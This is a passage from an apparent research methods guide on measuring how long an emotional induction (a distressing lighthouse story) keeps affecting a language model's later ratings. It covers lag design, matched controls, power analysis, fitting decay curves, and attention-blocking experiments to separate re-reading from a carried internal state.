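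Switching tasks can also affect a model's performance even when no emotion has been induced. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task switches in *LLM Task Interference* and found that many significantly worsened performance on the later task. Current models may be less affected, but every filler still needs runs without the distressing story. Otherwise, an effect of doing arithmetic before judging a job offer could be mistaken for a change in the spillover.

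Reading worked solutions to arithmetic problems may demand little of a model, so the model should solve the problems itself. It then writes part of the filler, and its answers could carry emotional tone. Restricting each answer to a number leaves little room for this.

The cheerful filler is a second induction, like the relaxation exercises that Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4, so its results are evidence about persistence only when compared with those from the drainage text.

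### Spacing the lags

The lags should increase by large multiples, for example 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens. With five evenly spaced lags over the same range, the second measurement would come at 12,500 tokens. If spillover halved every 500 tokens, practically all of it would be gone by then, and the experimenter would not learn how quickly it had faded. If a pilot shows a large drop between 100 and 1,000 tokens, another lag at 300 would be more useful than one at 30,000.

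Wang used similar spacing, testing planted content after 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 conversation turns. *Old Habits Die Hard* found that the previous turn had much more influence than the turns before it, which is another reason to measure often at the start.

Matching the lags to the minutes used in human experiments won't work, because there is no single correct way to convert minutes to tokens. A person reading 240 words a minute gets through 1,200 words, or about 1,600 tokens, in five minutes, but someone who spends that time watching kaleidoscope patterns reads nothing. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 15,000 tokens in five minutes, and can read a prompt of that length much faster.

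Fillers of 100 tokens or more should all end with the same 100 tokens, so that the text just before the question stays constant. The experimenter should also confirm that the story is still in the context window, because some software drops or summarises the oldest messages when a conversation gets long. To check, the experimenter can ask the model a simple question about the story, such as the keeper's name, in separate copies of the conversation. If the model can answer at 10,000 tokens but not at 50,000, the software may have removed the story.

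A longer filler also lengthens the whole prompt. For one or two of the lags, the experimenter can add more drainage text before the induction to bring the total to 50,000 tokens. If the spillover at a lag of 1,000 is the same with and without this extra text, prompt length is unlikely to explain the decay.

The decay profile may also depend on the model's training. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared repetition priming in people and language models at the same lags. Priming varied with lag in people and in versions of the models trained to follow instructions, but not in base models, which have learned only to predict text. The study used repeated words instead of emotional text, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from a base model applies to the chat model built from it.

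### Choosing the test task

The main test task should share no words or theme with the induction. An ambiguous job offer can follow the lighthouse story as long as the story doesn't mention work going badly, money or taking risks. A short script can find shared words, but a person should check for shared themes, because "redundancy" and "the firm let him go" share a theme but no words.

A second test task should be close in meaning to the story, such as rating how lonely a widower who lives alone probably is. In the results from Fan, the effects were clear on near questions but only 0.03 to 0.13 standard deviations on distant ones. An experimenter who used only distant questions might therefore find no effect at any lag and be unable to tell whether the induction had failed. Distant questions are still needed, because long-lasting priming would be enough to explain a positive result on near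 questions.

The model should answer each question at each lag in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it can't draw on its earlier answers, including any about its own mood.

The test also needs items whose ratings can vary. In the human part of *Automatic or Controlled?*, priming clearly weakened with lag when measured by response times, but the weakening was not significant when measured by accuracy. Accuracy was already between 92% and 97%, so it had little room to vary. A job offer that is rated 9 in almost every run would have the same problem.

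### Why every lag needs its own control

The tone of a long conversation can change without any induction. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and a judge model scored the tone of each message. Positivity rose and negativity fell across the debates as a whole, though by different amounts in different models.

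| Model | Positivity, early to late | Negativity, early to late |
|---|---:|---:|
| All debates | 0.156 to 0.479 | 0.311 to 0.128 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.363 to 0.705 | 0.178 to 0.039 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.252 to 0.612 | 0.306 to 0.119 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.157 to 0.503 | 0.328 to 0.121 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.126 to 0.285 | 0.371 to 0.241 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.116 to 0.189 | 0.413 to 0.317 |
| Nemotron | 0.193 to 0.165 | 0.219 to 0.117 |

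Suppose a distressing story lowered positivity by 0.10 throughout conversations like these. The late score would be 0.379 instead of 0.479. An experimenter who compared 0.379 with the early score of 0.156 would conclude that the story had made the model much more positive. Comparing it with the late score of 0.479 from runs without the story gives the correct effect of −0.10.

Debates begin with disagreement, so much of this drift may come from the two sides finding common ground. Other conversations could drift less, or in the opposite direction. Fixed filler avoids drift in the model's own replies, but 50,000 tokens of drainage text might still change how it rates a job offer. Spillover at lag $L$ should therefore always be a difference between runs of the same length:

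$$S(L)=\overline{R}_{\text{distressing}}(L)-\overline{R}_{\text{matched}}(L)$$

where $\overline{R}$ is the average rating. Runs with no induction show separately how the filler alone affects the rating at each lag.

Even this control can't fully solve the problem when the model writes the filler. Ko and Geiping found that each model tended to settle into its own style over a long conversation. Runs with and without the distressing story could become more alike because both settle into that style. The spillover would really have shrunk, but the story's effect might have lasted much longer if fixed text had followed it.

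### A worked design

The following design tests one model, using filler that is fixed except for the arithmetic answers. It has 200 item sets, each with its own topic, distressing story, matched passage and job offer. It uses many stories because running one story 1,000 times would show only that story's effect.

| Part of the design | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Induction | Distressing story, matched passage, or none (the first two about 400 tokens each) |
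| Filler: varying length | Drainage text of 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 tokens |
| Filler: varying content | 1,000 tokens of the same topic, several topics, arithmetic or cheerful text |
| Question | Job offer, widower's loneliness, or five things in a painting |
| Runs | Five for each question, each in a separate copy of the conversation |

Nine fillers, three inductions and 200 item sets produce 5,400 different prompts before the final question. With three questions and five runs of each, the model gives 81,000 short answers. If the software processes each prompt only once and reuses the result for all 15 answers, the model processes about 40 million tokens. Dropping the 50,000-token lag, the longest, would cut that total by about three-quarters.

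The number of item sets needed depends on the smallest spillover worth detecting. Related studies give a rough idea of the initial effect. From the means and standard deviations in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), writing about gratitude changed simulated people's later answers by about 0.47 standard deviations, and writing about a lack of control by about 0.72. These figures combine several questions, including some closely related to the writing, so they probably overstate the effect on answers about an unrelated job offer.

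For an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of item sets is:

$$n=\frac{7.85\left(\sigma_s^2+2\sigma_r^2/m\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the true effect between item sets, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between repeated runs of the same prompt, and $m$ is the number of runs per prompt. The factor of 2 is there because each comparison involves two averages. Suppose a pilot finds an initial spillover of 0.7 points, with $\sigma_s^2=0.46$ and $\sigma_r^2=0.75$.

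| Spillover to detect | Item sets with 1 run | Item sets with 5 runs | Item sets with no run-to-run noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 points (all of it) | 32 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.35 points (half) | 126 | 49 | 30 |
| 0.175 points (a quarter) | 503 | 195 | 118 |

A study large enough to detect the initial effect could easily miss what remains of it later. With 32 item sets and one run of each prompt, the spillover might stop being statistically significant at 1,000 tokens even if half of it remained.

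The last column applies if the experimenter can read the probability the model gives to each rating. The average rating is then the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability, so repeated runs are unnecessary. This works only if the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning first.

With 200 item sets and five runs, an observed spillover of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.12 points. This would rule out a remaining effect of a quarter of the original size, but not a smaller one. Differences between fillers are harder to detect because each compares two spillover estimates, and both have error. If those errors are independent, the design can reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 points.

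These calculations assume that the experimenter chooses one main lag in advance, such as 10,000 tokens. Testing all five lags with a strict correction for multiple comparisons would raise the requirement from 195 to about 290 item sets. If the initial effect is only 0.13 standard deviations, the larger of Fan's two distant effects, the experimenter would need about 460 item sets just to detect it at lag zero. In that case, finding a stronger induction or a more sensitive test task would be better than running the full design.

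Technical failures can also be mistaken for results. Shin and colleagues initially found that two leading models seemed to resist emotional pressure. One had run out of tokens while reasoning and returned replies with a median length of 46 characters, and the other had returned empty responses. Both models were vulnerable once the researchers fixed the settings. In a persistence test, such failures could become more common as the prompt gets longer, producing a convincing but false decay profile.

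Missing answers can cause a similar problem. When Fan steered a model most strongly, only 72% to 77% of its responses were usable, and the usable responses may have differed from the rest.

| Fault | How it shows in the data | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The induction has no effect | Spillover is near zero at every lag, including zero | Run a pilot first, and check the near question |
| The story and the test task share a theme | The rating changes for one "unrelated" task but not for others | Try a second unrelated task |
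| The only control is at lag zero | Spillover seems to grow or reverse, and ratings without induction also change with lag | Compare runs of the same length |
| The filler is emotional | Without induction, ratings differ between fillers of equal length | Replace the filler |
| The model's replies carry the tone | Spillover hardly declines, and raters can guess the induction | Swap the replies or use fixed text |
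| An earlier answer is still in the conversation | Later ratings closely match earlier ones | Use separate copies |
| The software removes the story | Spillover vanishes abruptly at one length, and the model can't name the keeper | Turn off summarising, or shorten the filler |
| Replies are empty or cut short | Missing or very short answers become more common at long lags | Compare failure rates before analysing ratings |
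| Ratings are near the end of the scale | Most ratings are 9 or 10, or 1 or 2 | Choose a more ambiguous offer |
| One story causes most of the effect | Spillover disappears when the analysis leaves out one item set | Use more stories |
| The company updates the model during the study | Ratings in every condition change on the same date | Run all conditions in mixed order and record the version |

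## Fitting and reading the decay curve

The experimenter can now fit a curve to the spillover values $S(L)$, each of which is the difference between runs of the same length at lag $L$. A model that only re-reads the story would show a slow decline, but so could a state that fades at several rates, so the shape of the curve is weaker evidence than it seems. The change in half-lag as the story gets longer is more informative.

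### Three candidate curves

The simplest curve is an exponential decay to zero, in which every additional token removes the same fraction of what is left:

$$S(L)=S_0\,e^{-L/\tau}$$

$S_0$ is the spillover with no filler, and $\tau$ sets the speed. The half-lag is $\tau\ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$.

The second curve decays exponentially to a floor $F$ instead of zero, like the function that McKone fitted to repetition priming:

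$$S(L)=F+(S_0-F)\,e^{-L/\tau}$$

The third is a hyperbolic decline, which keeps slowing down:

$$S(L)=\frac{S_0}{1+L/h}$$

Its half-lag is $h$. Losing half of the remainder takes another $2h$ tokens, and the next halving takes $4h$.

The table compares the three curves using invented values. Each starts at 0.70 points and has a half-lag of 1,000 tokens, and the floor is 0.14.

| Lag (tokens) | Exponential to zero | Exponential to a floor | Hyperbolic |
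|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 tokens could not tell these curves apart. Two lags are never enough, because the exponential and hyperbolic curves each have two adjustable constants and can fit any two declining points exactly. The floor curve has three constants, so it can usually fit three points exactly. Even with many lags, the exponential and hyperbolic curves are hard to distinguish before the half-lag, where they differ by less than 5% of the initial spillover. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* followed its emotion signal for only 400 tokens, which would be too short to identify the curve if the half-lag were about that long.

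Different pairs of curves may need different lags to tell them apart. At 4,000 tokens the exponential has almost reached zero, but the hyperbola and the floor curve are nearly equal and only separate clearly at 10,000 tokens or more. With the variances assumed in the worked design, distinguishing the exponential from the hyperbola would take about 640 item sets at 4,000 tokens and about 1,500 at 10,000, and distinguishing the hyperbola from the floor curve would take about 370 at 50,000. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the rest of each curve as known. The design's 200 item sets are enough to show that a quarter of the effect remains, but not to identify the curve.

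### Comparing the fits

A common way to compare curves is to add up the squared misses, each divided by the squared standard error at that lag, and then charge two points for every adjustable constant:

$$\text{AIC}=\sum_i\frac{\left(S_{\text{observed}}(L_i)-S_{\text{fitted}}(L_i)\right)^2}{SE_i^2}+2k$$

AIC stands for Akaike information criterion, $k$ is the number of constants, and a lower AIC is better. If adding a floor reduces the first term by 1.5, the floor isn't worth the extra constant. AIC differences of less than about 2 are usually too small to favour either curve.

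The percentage of variance explained is a poor guide for choosing between curves. McKone's function and Merema and Speelman's curve each explained almost all the variance, yet they differ on whether priming ever stops fading.

Some analysts take the logarithm of the spillover before fitting, so that an exponential decay becomes a straight line. But when the true spillover is near zero, about half of the estimates will be negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. Dropping those estimates leaves only the positive ones, so the spillover falsely appears to level off above zero. Fitting the curve to the spillover itself avoids this problem.

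The other mistake is to treat the lags as independent. The same 200 item sets appear at every lag, so an unusually effective set of stories would raise the whole curve. To allow for this, the experimenter can draw 200 item sets at random with replacement, refit the curves, and repeat this about 1,000 times to see how much the constants vary.

A curve is more convincing if it predicts new data than if it only fits data already collected. The experimenter could fit all three curves to the lags up to 4,000 tokens, record each curve's prediction for a lag of 50,000 tokens, and only then test that lag.

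### A slow decline without any state

Re-reading alone can produce the hyperbolic curve. Consider one attention head at the moment the model answers the job-offer question. The window contains $m$ tokens of induction and $L$ tokens of filler. Every filler token has the same attention score $s$, and every induction token scores higher by $d$. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the induction's share of the head's attention is:

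$$A(L)=\frac{m\,e^{s+d}}{m\,e^{s+d}+L\,e^{s}}=\frac{m\,e^{d}}{m\,e^{d}+L}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $m\,e^d$ gives $1/(1+L/(m\,e^d))$, which is the hyperbolic curve with a half-lag of $m\,e^d$.

The table gives the share for an induction of 200 tokens. The last row is for a state that decays exponentially with $\tau=1{,}000$, so it keeps 99.9% of its strength from one token to the next.

| Source of the effect | Left after 200 tokens | After 2,000 | After 20,000 | Half-lag (tokens) |
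|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Re-reading, $d=0$ | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Re-reading, $d=2$ | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 1,478 |
| Re-reading, $d=5$ | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 29,683 |
| Exponential state | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.000000002 | 693 |

With a score advantage of 5, the story still gets 60% of the head's attention after 20,000 tokens of neutral text. A state with this rate of decay has effectively vanished by then. We would therefore expect spillover at a very long lag from a head that attends strongly to the story, and seeing it would count against such a state.

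This example idealises one head. Real filler tokens vary in score, and a model has hundreds of heads or more, but the general result is well established. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, notes that the largest attention weight approaches zero as the input grows. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a relevant token needs a score advantage that grows with the logarithm of the context length to keep a constant share. In the example, keeping half of the head's attention on the story requires a score advantage of 2.3 at 2,000 tokens and 4.6 at 20,000.

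In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues measured this dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model they had trained to find the document that answers a query. They put 500 to 10,000 documents in the context and calculated how much of one layer's attention output came from the correct document. The last column shows the formula's predictions when its one constant is set to match the first row.

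| Documents in context | Measured share | Share predicted by the formula |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The comparison is rough because the researchers measured output rather than attention weights. Still, the share fell much faster than a constant advantage would imply. The right document's score dropped as the corpus grew, and many of the other documents were chosen because they resembled a right answer. Neutral text about drainage should compete less with a distressing story than those documents did with the right one.

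Distance can't explain the drop, because the model gave every document the same position numbers. What changed was the number of competitors.

A smaller share of attention doesn't necessarily have a proportionally smaller effect on behaviour. In the same task, the commercial model Gemini-3-flash's accuracy at finding the right document fell from 95.0% among 500 documents to 16.2% among 10,000. But *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that the rate at which attention weakened did not predict retrieval accuracy across models. The formula is therefore best used to predict the pattern of the spillover rather than its size.

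### When a state produces the same curve

A hyperbolic curve doesn't prove re-reading either. Some current models have a fading state built into their design. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) explains that 69 of the 93 layers in the model Kimi K3 carry a state of fixed size from token to token instead of a growing cache. At each token, the layer multiplies the state by factors of at most 1, then adds new information. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same type of layer for three of every four layers.

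These states do not fade at a single rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* has a separate decay factor for each row of the state, and *Super Apriel* (2026) points out that some parts can therefore keep information for a long time while others turn over quickly. The sum of many exponentials with different rates falls fast at first and slowly later. If the rates $r$ themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$, the sum is exactly the hyperbolic curve:

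$$\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-hr}\,e^{-rL}\,dr=\frac{1}{1+L/h}$$

The same thing can happen when the experimenter averages over stories. If each story's effect faded exponentially but at its own rate, the average could look hyperbolic.

### Making the story longer

Re-reading and a fading state predict different relationships between the length of the induction story and the half-lag. With re-reading, the half-lag is $m\,e^d$, so doubling the story's length doubles the half-lag. With a state that fades at a fixed rate, the half-lag is the same for any story length, even if a longer story has a larger effect at the start.

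Suppose a 200-token story lowers the rating by 0.70 points at lag zero, an 800-token story lowers it by 0.90, and the half-lag for the shorter story is 1,478 tokens. After 2,000 tokens of filler, the re-reading explanation predicts 0.30 points of spillover from the shorter story and 0.67 from the longer one, while the state explanation predicts 0.27 and 0.35. The predictions differ by 0.32 points for the longer story but only 0.03 for the shorter one, which would barely distinguish the two explanations.

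Two story lengths are not enough, however, because ratings can only change so much. Suppose 200 tokens of distress already produce the largest change the story can cause. A longer story could still make the underlying state stronger, and the state would then take longer to weaken to the point where the rating recovers. Each doubling of the story would add one half-lag:

| Story length (tokens) | Half-lag from re-reading | Half-lag from a fixed-rate state | The same state when ratings hit a limit |
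|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| 400 | 2,960 | 1,480 | 2,960 |
| 800 | 5,910 | 1,480 | 4,430 |
| 1,600 | 11,820 | 1,480 | 5,910 |

The first and last columns agree at 400 tokens and differ by a factor of two at 1,600. The experimenter therefore needs at least three story lengths, preferably covering a wide range.

Several other things could blur the result:

- **The extra text may be weaker.** If the second half of a long story is mostly scenery, the average score advantage falls and the half-lag grows less than the formula predicts. Each additional passage should be about as distressing as the first.
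- **Other tokens take a share.** Much of a head's attention often goes to a *sink*, usually the first token in the window, when nothing earlier is a good match. If the question and the sinks together weigh as much as $Z$ filler tokens, the half-lag becomes $m\,e^d+Z$. With $Z=3{,}000$, doubling a 200-token story raises it from about 4,480 to 5,960, an increase of only a third. Plotted against story length, the half-lags would still lie on a rising straight line.
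- **Some models counteract dilution.** They multiply attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, give a theoretical justification for this kind of scaling, as used in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending the context window. If the score advantage itself grew as $\ln n$ in a context of $n$ tokens, the story's share would hardly fall, and re-reading alone would produce a high floor. If it grew half as fast, doubling the story would roughly quadruple the half-lag.
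- **Heads differ.** *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that no single scaling suits every head. The model's half-lag will reflect a mixture of them.
- **A state may fade at several rates.** A short story can fill the fast-fading part of the state, while the slow part keeps building up as the story continues. With equal input to two parts that have time constants of 100 and 10,000 tokens, going from 200 to 800 tokens of story raises the half-lag from about 3,300 to 5,700.

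The test is therefore most useful when the result is extreme. A state that fades at one rate could not easily explain a half-lag that quadruples when the story gets four times longer. Re-reading could not easily explain a half-lag that stays the same from 200 to 1,600 tokens, unless sinks or the question dominate the total.

### How models use distant text

Before transformers, a typical language model could not reread earlier text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and passes on a state of fixed size. Earlier text could influence its predictions only through that state.

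"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away" measures how much context a language model uses by shortening the text available to it. The model used about 200 tokens on average, and more text improved its predictions by only about 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back did not affect its predictions, but replacing them with random text did. The model's state had lost the order of distant words but kept rough information about their topic.

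This is closer to a mood than to a memory of particular sentences, and it shows that a carried state can preserve the general character of a text after the details are gone. However, the models were small and trained on news and Wikipedia articles, so we can't infer from the 200-token figure how long a state would last in a current model. The range also depended on the word being predicted. The models needed only the last ten tokens to predict words like "the", but more than 200 to predict rare words.

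Transformers can use text from much further back but often don't need to. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took passages of up to 7,000 tokens and looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which three models could still predict the next word correctly and confidently. In 75% to 80% of cases, 96 tokens or fewer were enough. For long documents, the number of cases needing a given amount of context roughly followed a power law with an exponent between −1.5 and −2, so cases that needed ten times as much context were 30 to 100 times rarer but still occurred.

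The analysis included only words that the models could predict with the full context, and matching the models' whole range of likely next words took more text. Even so, the average next word would be an insensitive test of spillover because it rarely depends on anything thousands of tokens away. An ambiguous judgement is more likely to show a small influence.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where attention goes in Mistral-7B. Across passages of 2,048 tokens, about 60% of attention went to sinks. Of the rest, about half went to the nearest 64 tokens and 18% to meaningful words further back.

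He also hid a numerical code and three similar decoys in a long document, then asked for the code either by using the exact word attached to it or by describing the same thing in different words. Llama-3.1-70B answered 99% of the described questions when the code was 1,000 tokens back, 75% at 20,000 tokens, and none of 82 at 128,000. With the exact word, it answered 77 of 82 at 128,000.

The same passage at the same distance can therefore have very different decay profiles, depending on how the question refers to it. A job-offer question shares no words with the distressing story, so it resembles the described questions more than the named ones. If tone behaves like Oskin's codes, re-reading might contribute little at 50,000 tokens. But retrieving a code is very different from being influenced by a tone, and an attention head could respond to emotional language without any shared words.

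Oskin's results also suggest that an effect can fade and come back. When smaller models first had to name the thing described, Mistral-7B's score on the distant codes rose from 9 to 56 out of 81. An experimenter could try something similar by ending the filler with a neutral sentence about a lighthouse, in both the matched-passage and distressing-story runs. None of the three curves can represent a rise in spillover. If spillover rose after that sentence, the earlier decline would have been at least partly a failure to retrieve the story. The filler in the main test should contain no words from the story, or the decay profile will reflect reminders as well as fading.

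### Separating a change of topic from length

So far the filler has mattered only through its length. To include interference, the experimenter can add a loss for each change of topic:

$$S(L,c)=S_0\,f(L)\,e^{-\kappa c}$$

Here $f(L)$ is the best-fitting length curve, scaled to start at 1; $c$ is the number of topic changes; and $\kappa$ measures the loss per change. The numbers below are invented.

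| Filler after the lighthouse story | Topic changes | Spillover |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 tokens on lighthouses | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 tokens on drainage | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 tokens on four other topics | 4 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 tokens on lighthouses | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 tokens on drainage | 1 | 0.29 |

The fillers in the second and third rows are the same length, so the ratio of their spillovers isolates the effect of changing topic. This gives $\kappa=\ln(0.50/0.40)=0.22$, a loss of 20%. The four-topic filler gives a similar value, $\ln(0.50/0.20)/4=0.23$ per change. If its spillover had been 0.40 instead, only the first change would have had an effect.

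An experimenter who used only the drainage text would see a fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and might attribute all of it to length. An exponential through those two points has a half-lag of about 1,240 tokens. With the lighthouse filler, which doesn't change the topic, the half-lag is about 2,060 tokens.

The 2,000-token rows show whether a new topic causes a single loss of spillover or makes it fade faster from then on. A single loss of 20% predicts a spillover of 0.29 for the drainage text at 2,000 tokens, which matches the table. If the drainage text had sped up the decay, spillover would have fallen by the same proportion in each 1,000 tokens, from 0.70 to 0.40 and then to 0.23.

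These effects are hard to measure precisely. The worked design can reliably detect a difference of 0.24 points between fillers, so it would probably detect the effect of four changes but miss that of one. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take more than 1,000 item sets. The filler about lighthouses may also contain cues to the story that keep the spillover artificially high, in which case $\kappa$ would include the effect of losing those cues.

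Interference is compatible with both explanations. In models like Kimi K3, the factors that shrink the state depend on the incoming text, so a new topic could make the state fade faster. In the re-reading formula, filler tokens whose scores are higher by $g$ count as $L\,e^g$ tokens instead of $L$. With $m=200$, $d=2$ and 2,000 filler tokens, raising $g$ from 0 to 1 cuts the story's share from 0.42 to 0.21.

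If the model is re-reading the story, the filler's effect should depend on how well it matches the question. A neutral passage about employment contracts should compete with the story for attention more than one about drainage does when the model rates a job offer, but less when it judges the widower's loneliness. A loss that depended on the question in this way would favour re-reading over a general weakening of a state.

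### Trying the method on a known state

The curve-fitting should first work on a system whose state is known. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, built a suitable one by giving a 7-billion-parameter language model an explicit emotional variable. Software outside the model stores this variable as three numbers, for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. After each turn, the software uses a list of emotional words to estimate the emotion in the latest exchange, updates the numbers, and describes them in the model's next prompt.

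The update rule gives the state $a_t$ a momentum $u_t$:

$$u_{t+1}=\mu u_t+(1-\mu)(\hat a_t-a_t),\qquad a_{t+1}=a_t+u_{t+1}$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the latest estimate and $\mu$ sets the inertia. Subaharan ran the same 25-turn conversation five times for each of four agents. The user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. One agent was a stateless control that used only the current estimate.

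He measured *hysteresis*, the area between the pleasantness score's path down and its path back up. He also counted the runs in which the score became positive again after its lowest point. The last column comes from the update rule, not his experiment, and assumes a steady bad mood at the start and only neutral turns after that.

| Agent | Hysteresis | Runs that recovered | Neutral turns until less than half the mood is left |
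|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stateless | 0 | 0 of 5 | No stored mood |
| No momentum ($\mu=0$) | 4.36 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Moderate inertia ($\mu=0.8$) | 6.85 | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| High inertia ($\mu=0.95$) | 21.19 | 0 of 5 | 5 |

Hysteresis ranks the agents correctly, but it is not a good measure of how long a state lasts. With $\mu=0$ the rule reduces to $a_{t+1}=\hat a_t$, so the variable retains nothing older than the previous turn's estimate, yet hysteresis is still 4.36. The stateless agent's hysteresis of zero is not an independent result, since Subaharan describes it as zero "by construction".

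His formula can also give a positive value without any memory. If a user's messages move a memoryless score from 0 to −0.25 to −0.5 and then to 0.15 and 0.8, the area is 1.2 because the messages were happier at the end than at the start. The recovery count is no more reliable, because it is 0 of 5 for both the agent with no stored mood and the agent with the most persistent mood.

None of the three decay curves would fit the momentum agents either. During neutral turns, their mood follows $a_{t+1}=2\mu a_t-\mu a_{t-1}$, which oscillates. With $\mu=0.8$, a mood of −1 passes zero on the fourth turn and reaches +0.48 on the sixth. An experimenter would find almost no spillover at turn 4, and at turn 6 would find that the distressing story had made the agent cheerful. Someone who expected a steady decline and measured only one lag could therefore miss a real state.

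A better calibration would use a simpler variable that keeps 90% of its value each turn, which gives an exponential decay with a half-lag of 6.6 turns. The experimenter would send one distressing message followed by neutral ones and ask about the job offer at each lag in a separate copy. The prompt should describe the variable but include none of the earlier conversation, so the model cannot re-read it. If the analysis didn't find an exponential with a half-lag near 6.6 turns, its results for an ordinary model would be hard to trust.

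Running the stateless agent the same way should give no spillover at any lag. Restoring its earlier conversation would show the decay profile of a model that has the text but no explicit emotional variable.

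## Finding where the lasting effect is held

A decay curve shows how long spillover lasts but not where it comes from. Suppose a model and a user discuss municipal drainage for 1,000 tokens after the distressing story, and the story still lowers the job-offer rating by 0.40 points. The model may be attending directly to the story when it answers. It may also be using the keys and values of the drainage tokens, which it computed when it could attend to the story. Or the story may have made the model's replies about drainage gloomier, and the wording of those replies could be lowering the rating.

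With an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, the experimenter can remove these sources one at a time.

### Three versions of the same run

1. Leave everything in place. The model processes the story, the drainage conversation and the job offer as usual. The spillover is 0.40.
2. Block attention to the story during the test task. The model processes the story and the conversation as before, and the software keeps the conversation's key-value cache. When the job offer arrives, the software sets every attention score for a story token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero. The drainage tokens keep whatever they took from the story. The spillover is 0.10.
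3. Delete the story and have the model recompute the cache for the conversation from its words alone. The spillover is 0.04.

The experimenter runs each version after both the distressing story and the matched passage. If the three sources simply add up, subtraction gives the size of each:

| Source | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---:|
| Re-reading | 0.40 − 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Representations of the filler tokens | 0.10 − 0.04 | 0.06 |
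| Wording of the filler | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In this example, three-quarters of the effect comes from re-reading and can be explained without anything like a mood. Blocking attention serves the same purpose as amnesia did in the studies of sad films.

With fixed filler, deleting both the story and the matched passage leaves identical text, so the third version must give zero spillover. Any spillover beyond run-to-run noise means the software has not removed the story properly.

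Small contributions are hard to measure. The worked design uses 200 item sets and five runs, which gives a margin of error of about 0.12 points for each spillover and 0.17 for the difference between two. The 0.30-point estimate for re-reading would be clearly above zero, but the other two estimates would not. Reliably detecting a spillover of 0.04 points would take about 3,700 item sets.

Looking at the attention weights would be easier than these interventions but can't replace them, because the weights show which tokens the model draws on without showing what information those tokens supply. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that while a model replied to emotional messages, 5.8% of its attention went to the user's message and 44.7% to template tokens, the markers that a chat format adds around messages. Emotional words in the message received 1.89 times as much attention per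 token as other words, so some re-reading of emotional content seems likely. But a template token can also hold information that the model took from the message earlier.

### Blocking the right connections

The block has to cover every token of the question and the answer. If it covers only the last token, earlier words of the question can still attend to the story and pass the information on. The block should also cover all the model's layers at first, because information can bypass a block in a single layer. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, addresses this by also blocking groups of neighbouring layers.

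Once a full block has removed the effect, narrower blocks can show where the model reads the story. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) did this with a phrase that makes a model change language. Removing the phrase's cache entries from only the late layers didn't weaken its effect, but the effect gradually weakened as the researchers extended the removal back towards layer 17. They removed the entries by setting them to zero, which differs slightly from blocking attention because a key of zeros gets a score of 0 and can still receive some weight.

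The first token in the context window should stay visible to later tokens because it often serves as an attention sink. *All for One* (2025) found that removing attention to it severely hurt performance. The story therefore shouldn't come first. A short neutral instruction can precede it and stay unblocked.

Hiding 400 tokens of any kind could also disturb the model. Blocking the matched passage in its own runs cancels much of this disturbance, but the experimenter should also try hiding 400 tokens of drainage text instead of the story. If that reduces the spillover just as much, the result is only weak evidence that the spillover depends on the story. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) makes the general case for blocking other connections in the same layers as a control.

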